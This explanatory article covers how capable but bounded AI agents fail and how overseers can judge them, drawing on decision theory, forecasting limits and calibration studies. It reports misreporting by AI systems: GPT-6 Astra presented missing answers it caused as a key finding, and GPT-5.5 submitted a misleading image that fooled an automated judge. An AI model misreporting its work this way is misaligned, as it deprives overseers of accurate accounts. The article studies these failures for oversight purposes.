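# How highly capable but bounded AI agents fail, and how to oversee them

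## What a highly capable but bounded agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to pursue a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. Agents write and run software, search the web, fill in forms and send messages. A highly capable but bounded agent outperforms skilled people in many domains, but identifiable limits still hold back its results. These limits are how much computing it can use, what information it has, how far it can test things in the real world, and how well it coordinates with other agents and with people.

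Every physical system has limits, so a limit meets the second condition only if loosening it would change the result. For example, an agent that fails at a job with one hour of computing but succeeds with ten was limited by computing. If it fails both times, something else caused the failure, perhaps a lack of skill. The same agent can therefore be bounded in one job and not in another.

### Basic concepts

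Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. Companies also charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models of late 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

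The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the work so far and any documents the agent has opened. On a long job, older material has to be dropped or summarized. The training cutoff is the date at which the model's training text ends. For anything later, the model depends on what someone puts into the context window or what it looks up. The model looks things up and acts through tool calls. It writes a request in a fixed format, for example to run a search, start a program or send an email, and the software around it, called a scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result as text.

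Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives itself an 80% chance on each of a hundred tasks, it completes about eighty of them. A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take twenty minutes of the owner's time a month. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the experiment before the business opened, but even a year of trading would have given only one outcome to compare with that estimate.

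A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. Misalignment differs from error, since an agent with the intended aims can still do damage if it gets a fact wrong.

### The four limits

An agent with limited computing often cannot check every option, so it settles for one that looks good enough, much as someone planning the seating for 200 wedding guests does. More computing usually produces a better answer but takes more time and money. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It produced 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. O'Shei notes that such delays and costs multiply when an agent calls the model again after every tool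 result. Cheaper hardware makes more computing affordable, but formal results show that some problems stay out of reach of any realistic amount of computing.

The information limit means that an agent has only its training text, up to the cutoff, and whatever it has read since. It may therefore act confidently on outdated information, like a driver with last year's map heading for a bridge that has since closed. Skill can make up for part of what is missing. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, there seemed to be no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out the rest. But an agent may not use the information it has. When Mollick had the model rebuild a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it gathered Auden's own writings on the poems, then ignored them in its confident readings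 of the poems' rhythm and word choice.

Agents often have to commit to a plan before they can test it, so the plan may fail even if each choice in it was sensible. They can run a piece of code in seconds, but a medical treatment or a new price list takes weeks to try out, and some steps allow only one attempt. In a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes a test that measures this difficulty directly. The agent receives a sample of an unknown material, a simulator of how heat moves through it and the data from one heating experiment. The simulator may be wrong, for instance because the real sample contains a glued joint. The agent may design four more experiments, within set budgets for computing and for actions. It must then report the material's properties with 95% intervals and predict a measurement that it may not run. When the simulator omitted physics present in the real sample, only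 Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were reliable at default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, so extra computing made up for some of the missing experiments.

The coordination limit also affects people, as when two flatmates each assume that the other has paid the electricity bill. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each started by a lead agent to do one part of a job. But a subagent usually has its own context window, so the others learn what it finds out only if they receive a message about it. A thousand subagents add a great deal of computing, but their work may not fit together.

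Some shortfalls are hard to assign to any one of these four. Fable's first version of the Auden course was accurate but, in Mollick's word, "joyless"; the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Once Mollick complained, the model fixed each problem in minutes, but it had noticed none of them itself. Mollick could not tell whether the cause was a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness of the model. Missing information about what he wanted explains part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

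### Evidence that agents outperform skilled people

The clearest cases come from mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede describe several in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Hundreds more solutions followed in October, along with a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the argument.

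On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, according to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community behind Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

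De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and the Riemann proof takes more than 250,000 pages in ordinary prose. This is a serious point about the purpose of mathematics, but the first condition is still met because it concerns results, and generations of mathematicians had sought this one and failed.

### The Remote Labor Index

Tests on paid freelance work give a less favorable but more complete picture of what agents can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in 23 categories of work that include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200; the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. An agent receives the client's brief and input files and delivers finished work. Three human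 evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Evaluators explained in writing why the rest failed. Of the deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% had files that contradicted each other, with some deliverables counted in more than one category. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking means looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. This may largely explain why agents that prove famous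 theorems also hand in broken floor plans, since no program can test a floor plan the way a proof checker tests every line of a proof.

The rate then climbed quickly, reaching 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 by the summer of 2026, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the index. Part of that rise came from a better test setup. The Center gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents working alone tended to overrate their work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

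That figure shows both conditions. The agent equals or beats an experienced professional on about four projects in ten, often in a trade unrelated to software, but a client would have had reason to send back its work on the other six. The index also favors agents by leaving out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team. The information and coordination limits therefore hardly affect the score, and even 100% would not mean that agents could do all remote work.

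The Center for AI Safety found that, on the index, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken humans longer. The models it tested could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a trained person, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. An overseer therefore cannot judge the risk of failure by how long a job would take a person.

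An overseer also can't simply hand the grading to another AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On two newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 8.33%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom that its actual 3D model did not resemble. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and operate the software competently, which current agents do badly.

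Office work inside a single organisation yields a similar result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular tasks of Epoch AI, a research institute, and graded the work by its standards for staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task had an employee submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for the models it was studying so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer releases, and found that all of them fell short of what Epoch expects of its staff.

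### Why the combination matters for catastrophic risk

The harm an agent can do depends on its skills, access and speed. To avoid harm, it relies on foresight, which means knowing the state of what it acts on, testing a step before taking it for real, and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. The four limits weaken this foresight more than they weaken the agent's ability to do harm. For example, an agent can delete a company's records with one command, even though finding out who still needs them may take a week of asking around.

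Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that someone could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons, so the company blocks or reroutes many requests in those areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Anthropic's warning is about deliberate misuse, but an agent doing routine maintenance on a large network needs some of the same skills and can go wrong even when nobody intends harm.

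Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shut down the servers it no longer uses. A weak system gets the commands wrong, and either little happens or a technician notices and stops it. (Weak systems do sometimes cause large losses, as when a simple trading program has access to a big account, but only through the narrow access their builders gave them.) A near-perfect planner, the kind that theoretical writing on AI risk often assumes, would know that one apparently idle machine passes drug doses to the intensive care unit. It would shut that machine down only if it meant to, so the danger lies in its aims. The bounded agent falls between the two. It writes a flawless script and runs it across the whole network in seconds, but it relies on a three-month-old inventory, so it could shut down the intensive care machine without knowing what the machine does.

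An agent's limits also protect against some harms. An agent that runs out of money or loses track of its plan will not complete an elaborate attack, or any other harm that needs a long chain of correct steps. Limits offer little protection against harm that needs only one step. They also change over time, as thirteen months of Remote Labor Index results show. And a bounded agent can also be misaligned, which adds the dangers of misalignment to those of its limits.

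### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical research on how these agents fail starts from stated assumptions and derives what any agent with limited computing or information must get wrong. Its conclusions still apply to new models, but they don't show how often real agents face the situations those assumptions describe.

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the date on a document or the size of a budget, and compare what agents do. This makes experiments the best way to find causes. However, the tasks tend to be short and artificial, and the results go out of date quickly. A rate measured on the agents of October 2025 may be far off for agents a year later. Some experimenters run the same task many times, which can distinguish an agent that always makes the same mistake from one that makes a different mistake on each run.

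Business trials put an agent in charge of something like a shop for weeks or months. Small errors have time to build up, and customers do things that no experimenter would have thought of. Often there is only one run and nothing to compare it with, so it is hard to say which of the agent's limits caused a loss. Investigations of incidents outside tests reconstruct what an agent did, sometimes step by step from the logs. They prove that a kind of failure can happen but rarely establish how often it does, because investigators see only the failures that somebody noticed, and few organisations count the jobs that went well.

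## What theory predicts when computing and information are limited

Classical economics assumes that people and firms choose the action with the highest expected value, however much calculation that takes. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found the field of artificial intelligence, objected that real decision makers have limited time and ability to calculate. His alternative, bounded rationality, studies how they decide within those limits. Simon focused on satisficing, which means setting an acceptable level in advance and taking the first option that reaches it. For example, a homeowner might decide to accept the first offer of at least $300,000.

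### Bounded optimality

Satisficing describes many decisions well, but it doesn't explain how to design a good decision maker with limited resources. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, set out to define what such a design should achieve. They reject perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed. Computing the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial settings. They also reject the weaker requirement that an agent eventually find the right choice, because a chess program can meet it and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

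Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of single actions, since programs are what designers control. Take a machine M and an environment E. Every program l that runs on M will behave in some way in E and earn an expected score V(l, M, E). The bounded-optimal program has the highest score:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M.

Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines. Their example is a mail-sorting facility, where reading one address more carefully leaves less time for the next letter.

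A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for its machine, but it still makes mistakes. It may get some cases wrong because the time needed to get them right is more useful elsewhere. One bad decision is therefore weak evidence of a bad design, and even an optimally designed agent can make a harmful one.

Limits can also improve behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that near-complete cooperation becomes stable if both players are simple machines with limited memory.

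### The value of computation

An agent also has to decide when to stop thinking. The standard rule is to continue only while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the computing and the delay. The value of a further computation is therefore:

(expected value of the action chosen afterwards) − (expected value of the action the agent would choose now) − (cost of computing and delay).

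Suppose an agent is choosing between two suppliers. Supplier A will save $1,000. Supplier B has a 20% chance of saving $1,300 and an 80% chance of saving $800. B's average saving is $900, so the agent would choose A. A check that reveals B's true price would change the decision only in the 20% case, where it would gain $300. The check is therefore worth $60 on average, so the agent should make it if it costs $40.

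An agent that wrongly puts the chance at 5% values the same check at $15 and stops too early. If the real chance is 5% and the agent believes it is 20%, it pays $40 for a check worth $15 and may buy more like it. Overconfidence can therefore make an agent stop too early or too late. It skips checks it needs if it overrates its current plan, and keeps spending on a job it should have abandoned if it overrates its next attempt. Experiments have measured such overconfidence in current agents, but the rule itself gives only the direction of the mistake.

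Working out the exact value of a computation also takes computing, and Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original decision. Practical programs use rules of thumb instead. Many chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move found when time runs out. They always have a move ready, but someone still has to set the time limit. The problem is worse when a check requires a real-world experiment, which may take weeks.

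### The optimizer's curse

Agents often draft many plans, estimate the value of each and carry out the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen plan will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

The proof is short. Let X be an option's estimated value and V its true value, and suppose that the error X − V averages zero for every option. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. The agent chose c, so X<sub>c</sub> is at least as high as X<sub>b</sub>. Option b is the best, so V<sub>c</sub> is no higher than V<sub>b</sub>. It follows that

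X<sub>c</sub> − V<sub>c</sub> ≥ X<sub>b</sub> − V<sub>b</sub>.

The right-hand side averages zero, so the agent's disappointment, on the left-hand side, averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever errors might lead the agent to choose the wrong option.

When three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one unit apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and when they are three units apart, by 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which had given 0.22 for the one-unit case because of a simulation error.

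In a case closer to an agent's search, the agent estimates the values of 100 options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The true values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and each estimate adds an independent error from the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 2.5, or about 3.5. Because true values and errors vary equally, half of that is error on average, and the chosen option is worth about 1.8. An agent with perfect information would choose an option worth about 2.5 on average.

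| Options searched | Standard deviation of errors | Average estimate of chosen option | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Searching more options finds better plans, with diminishing gains, but also increases the disappointment. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which analyses choosing the best of N language model answers, uses the classical result that the highest of N standard normal draws averages roughly √(2 ln N) when N is large. Each tenfold increase in options therefore adds less than the one before. Halving the errors takes about four times as many independent tests of each option. A search of 100 options then finds a plan almost as good as a search of 1,000 with the original errors, and with a quarter of the disappointment.

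In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not mean the choice was bad. That is right if all the estimates are equally noisy, because the option with the highest estimate then still has the highest expected value. But an agent also has to decide whether to act at all. If carrying out the top-ranked of the 100 plans costs 2.5, the agent expects a profit of about 1.0 but loses about 0.7 on average.

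When some estimates are noisier than others, an agent can choose the wrong option. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and noise in decisions, points out that a fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many candidates from the group with the noisier scores. Similarly, an agent that ranks plans by raw estimates will tend to favour untried plans over familiar ones, because estimates for untried plans are usually noisier.

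People make a closely related mistake in auctions, known as the winner's curse. According to a review that *Decision System Engineering* cites, the winning bids in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winner paid $10.01 on average. In experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit but groups of six or seven lost money, which fits the prediction that the curse grows with the number of estimates.

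Language models that improve themselves face the same problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small models rewrite their own instructions, test the rewrites on a set of questions and keep the best one if it beat the current version. They measured the models' real accuracy on 600 other questions. The final test score overstated real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the models tested rewrites on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256.

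Hu and Tang study a loop that repeatedly rewrites instructions. They prove that if every rewrite is slightly harmful and each round uses fresh questions, performance will drift down even though every accepted change looks like a gain. In their experiments, most rewrites after the first did harm, but performance declined only in the exploratory runs, not in the pre-registered ones. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used removed the average bias, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

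### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian shrinkage. The agent starts from a prior, a description of how good options of this kind usually are, and moves each estimate towards it. With normal distributions the correction is:

corrected estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true value, and s and e are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. In the 100-option example, m is zero and the fraction is one half, so the agent cuts its estimate from 3.5 to 1.8, which is what the plan is worth on average. The formula also adjusts noisy estimates more than precise ones, which corrects the ranking of the options. If the prior is right, this adjustment completely removes the curse.

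But the agent has to know m, s and e. Suppose it believes the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is actually 1. It then multiplies the estimate by four fifths instead of one half, so it expects 2.8 but still gets 1.8.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to random groups of users. Shrinkage removed the bias when the prior was correct. When the prior mean was too low, it reduced the estimates of real effects too much. When a few effects were very large and the prior didn't allow for them, shrinkage could do worse than no correction. Mudd and colleagues designed a version that adjusts extreme results only slightly. On 167 experiments that Meta later repeated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% and their version reduced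 it by 21%. Some of the remaining error must come from noise in the repeats.

A wrong model of how actions lead to results can do more damage. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts well on data from a randomized trial, and the analysts use separate samples to choose and evaluate a treatment. The model still recommends a treatment from a range with very little data, where it predicts a large benefit but the true benefit is zero. Searching for exceptional plans tends to lead an agent into such ranges, because those plans have few precedents. Shrinkage should therefore work best where the agent needs it least, on routine jobs with long records.

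### Limits on prediction

Some systems are hard to predict even with a correct model, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Such systems are chaotic. If the starting error is δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after a time t is δe<sup>λt</sup>. A forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error the agent can tolerate. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

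t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

In a toy system whose errors double every two days, the error growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. A further 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement. The two-day doubling time is close to realistic, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that errors in AI weather models double about every 33 to 37 hours.

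Uncertainty can grow far faster. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

The formula overestimates how far ahead real weather can be forecast. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that errors in small features such as eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. Suppose a model forecasts storms seven days ahead, and each halving of its grid spacing reveals details whose errors double twice as fast as before. The first halving adds three and a half days, the next adds one and three quarters, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would bring the total to only 14 days, whereas better measurement in the toy system can extend the forecast without limit.

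Recent work with AI has made it less certain where that limit lies. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, and obtained skilful forecasts for at least 33 days. But they found those conditions by using the weather that followed, which isn't available when a real forecast is made. The adjustments reduced ten-day error by 86% in GraphCast but by at most 21% in a second AI model, so some of the gain must have come from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

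AI weather models also leave out part of the physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this helps the models forecast well. The training data omit the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without their rapid error growth. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a version of the Pangu-Weather model that advances one hour at a time instead of 24, error growth became more realistic, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't prove that a model represents its own uncertainty correctly.

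Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude from chaos that some abilities have a ceiling, even for an agent with unlimited computing. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't show humans are near them. The weather models support Sotala's argument, because they beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures with a tiny fraction of the computing, in a field where experts had worked for decades. The chaos argument rules out unlimited foresight, but an agent could still predict much further ahead than people do.

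An agent may also be able to control a system that it can't predict. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that Heninger's calculation describes the ball and doesn't show a limit on how well anyone can play, since a player has flippers. A page by AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's work, accepts that someone could steer a chaotic system by making suitable corrections faster than the errors grow. An agent that can observe and adjust every minute may therefore need far less foresight than one that has to commit to a month-long plan.

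An agent with poor foresight can also compensate by choosing a sturdier plan. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that most important tasks depend more on knowledge and slow trial and error than on computing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Lee that a smarter system could pick designs that tolerate uncertainty, just as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This works when such a design exists and the agent can recognise it, but recognising it also requires an estimate, so the optimizer's curse applies again.

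### How errors compound over many steps

Long jobs are prone to failure even if every step is easy. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the job, it completes n steps with probability p<sup>n</sup>. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The chance of having made no errors falls below one half at step 69. A 90% chance of completing 100 steps requires about 99.9% reliability per step.

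Catching and fixing errors changes this result the most. If the agent fixes nine out of ten errors before they do damage, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Better checking then helps as much as making a tenth as many mistakes, but it can't help once the agent has taken a step it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only backup.

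Errors are often correlated. An agent might understand 99 jobs in 100 and do every step of those correctly, but misunderstand the hundredth and get every step wrong. Its average reliability per step would be 99%, and it would complete 99% of its jobs. With the same reliability but independent errors, it would complete far fewer long jobs. The correlated failures are harder to fix, though, because an agent that has misunderstood a job will probably approve its own work. An early error can also cause later ones, as when an agent writes a wrong figure in its notes and then relies on it.

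Average reliability also hides differences in difficulty between steps. A job with 99 certain steps and one impossible step has an average reliability of 99% per step, but the agent fails the job every time. The overseer of such a job needs to find the hard step, and counting steps is little help.

The available evidence doesn't fit the simple formula well. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Hours of human work are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes, but if errors were independent and went unrepaired, success would probably have fallen somewhat on longer projects. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) suggests that errors build up in long chains of reasoning much as they do in chaotic systems, and describes the comparison as illustrative rather than empirical.

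### What theory cannot show

These results don't establish how large the effects are in real agents. The optimizer's curse depends on how noisy an agent's estimates are and how much its options really differ. A hundred slight variations on one plan may share the same mistake, so they don't behave like 100 independent draws. The prediction horizon depends on how fast errors grow in the system being predicted, and success on a long job depends on how many errors the agent repairs.

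Predictions can be quite uncertain even when their inputs are measured. Hu and Tang used separate pilot runs to predict how much the gains from rewrites accepted in a loop's first round would be overstated. With 16 test questions, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 percentage points and the observed figure was 9.1. The predictions for individual settings were much less accurate. In one setting the model predicted 5.9 points and the observed figure was 1.9; in another, the figures were 7.0 and 12.9. Each of those settings had only four to six rewrites accepted in the first round, so chance may explain part of the difference. Nobody yet has pilot measurements of this kind for an agent that runs a shop or maintains a hospital's network.

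## Experiments on self-assessment: success, time and cost

An agent that can tell when it is likely to fail can decline a job, ask for help or stop before it wastes money. Researchers test this ability by asking an agent for a forecast and comparing it with what happens. They may ask when the agent has read only the instructions, when it is partway through the task or when it has finished. The forecast may be of the chance of success, the tokens the task still needs or the time it will take. Researchers measure the outcome by, for example, running hidden tests on the agent's code or timing the run with a clock the agent can't change.

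### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an agent's stated confidence lies from its actual success rate. Researchers sort the estimates into bins, usually ten of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and compute:

ECE = Σ p<sub>b</sub> × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here p<sub>b</sub> is the share of estimates that fall in bin b, acc(b) is the agent's success rate on the tasks in that bin, and conf(b) is its average confidence on them. A perfectly calibrated agent scores zero.

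Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes four. It gave six of them a 95% chance of success, and three of those succeeded. It gave the other four a 75% chance, and one succeeded. The gap between estimate and success rate is 0.45 in the first bin and 0.50 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.47. The four successes and six failures form 24 pairs. The success had the higher estimate in 9 pairs, the failure did in 3, and the estimates tied in 12. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is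 (9 + 6)/24, or about 0.63.

If the agent had stated 40% on every task, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would not help anyone choose which results to check. If it had stated 95% on the four successes and 85% on the six failures, its ECE would be 0.53 and its AUROC would be 1. An overseer who knew that record could reject any result with an estimate below 90%.

Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past estimates and outcomes, anyone can fit a formula that turns a stated 90% into, say, 45%. But the formula keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't separate successes from failures any better than the agent's original estimates did.

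### Overconfidence in coding agents

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before and after the work. Beforehand, it could read the existing code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it could also see the finished patch (the first agent's changes to the code). In a variant of this review, the researchers instructed it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

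| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

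All three models greatly overestimated their success. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. The optimizer's curse cannot fully explain this, because the agents were already overconfident before they had any finished plans to choose between.

A user would have done better to ignore the agents' estimates and rely on each agent's overall success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Always giving an agent's true success rate, p, as the estimate would score p(1 − p), which is 0.23 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' own estimates, made before or after the work, scored at best 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

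In all three models, the estimates made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewer had more information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the finished patch helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate of success was 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

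Telling the reviewer to search for bugs produced the best calibration of the methods tested. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and put the chance at 25%. The fix failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, versus $0.23 for ordinary ones.

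For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the search lowered confidence by about the same amount on successful patches (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). A simple recalibration formula reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed patches, which would make them better at distinguishing failed patches from successful ones, but the samples were too small to confirm this.

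Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On 87% of tasks, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would probably succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers searched for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the optimism. In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

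### Decisions when failure is costly

Overconfidence matters most when it changes an agent's decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so to maximize expected profit, a model should accept whenever p is above 50%.

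The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract. In the instructions, the researchers warned that some contracts were very hard and that an earlier failure was a sign of overconfidence.

The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates, with some aversion to risk. But they overestimated their chances of success, so they earned less than they could have. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80% when the real chance is 50%, its estimate implies average earnings of 60 cents, but its actual average is zero.

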